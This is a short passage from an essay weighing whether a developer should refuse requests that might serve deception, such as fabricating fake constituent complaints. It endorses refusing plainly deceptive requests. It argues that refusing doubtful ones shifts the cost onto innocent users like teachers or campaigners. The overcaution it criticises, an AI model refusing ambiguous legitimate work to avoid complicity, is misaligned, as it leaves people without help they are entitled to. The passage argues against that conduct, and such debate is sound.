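The remaining argument is that a developer should not take part in deception, whatever anyone else does. A copywriter can refuse to invent 50 outraged pensioners even if a colleague will accept the job. This is a moral claim, so it doesn't depend on whether refusing changes the outcome, and it seems right for plainly deceptive requests. It is a poor reason to refuse doubtful ones, because the developer would be avoiding the risk of complicity at the expense of a teacher or a campaigner who has done nothing wrong.
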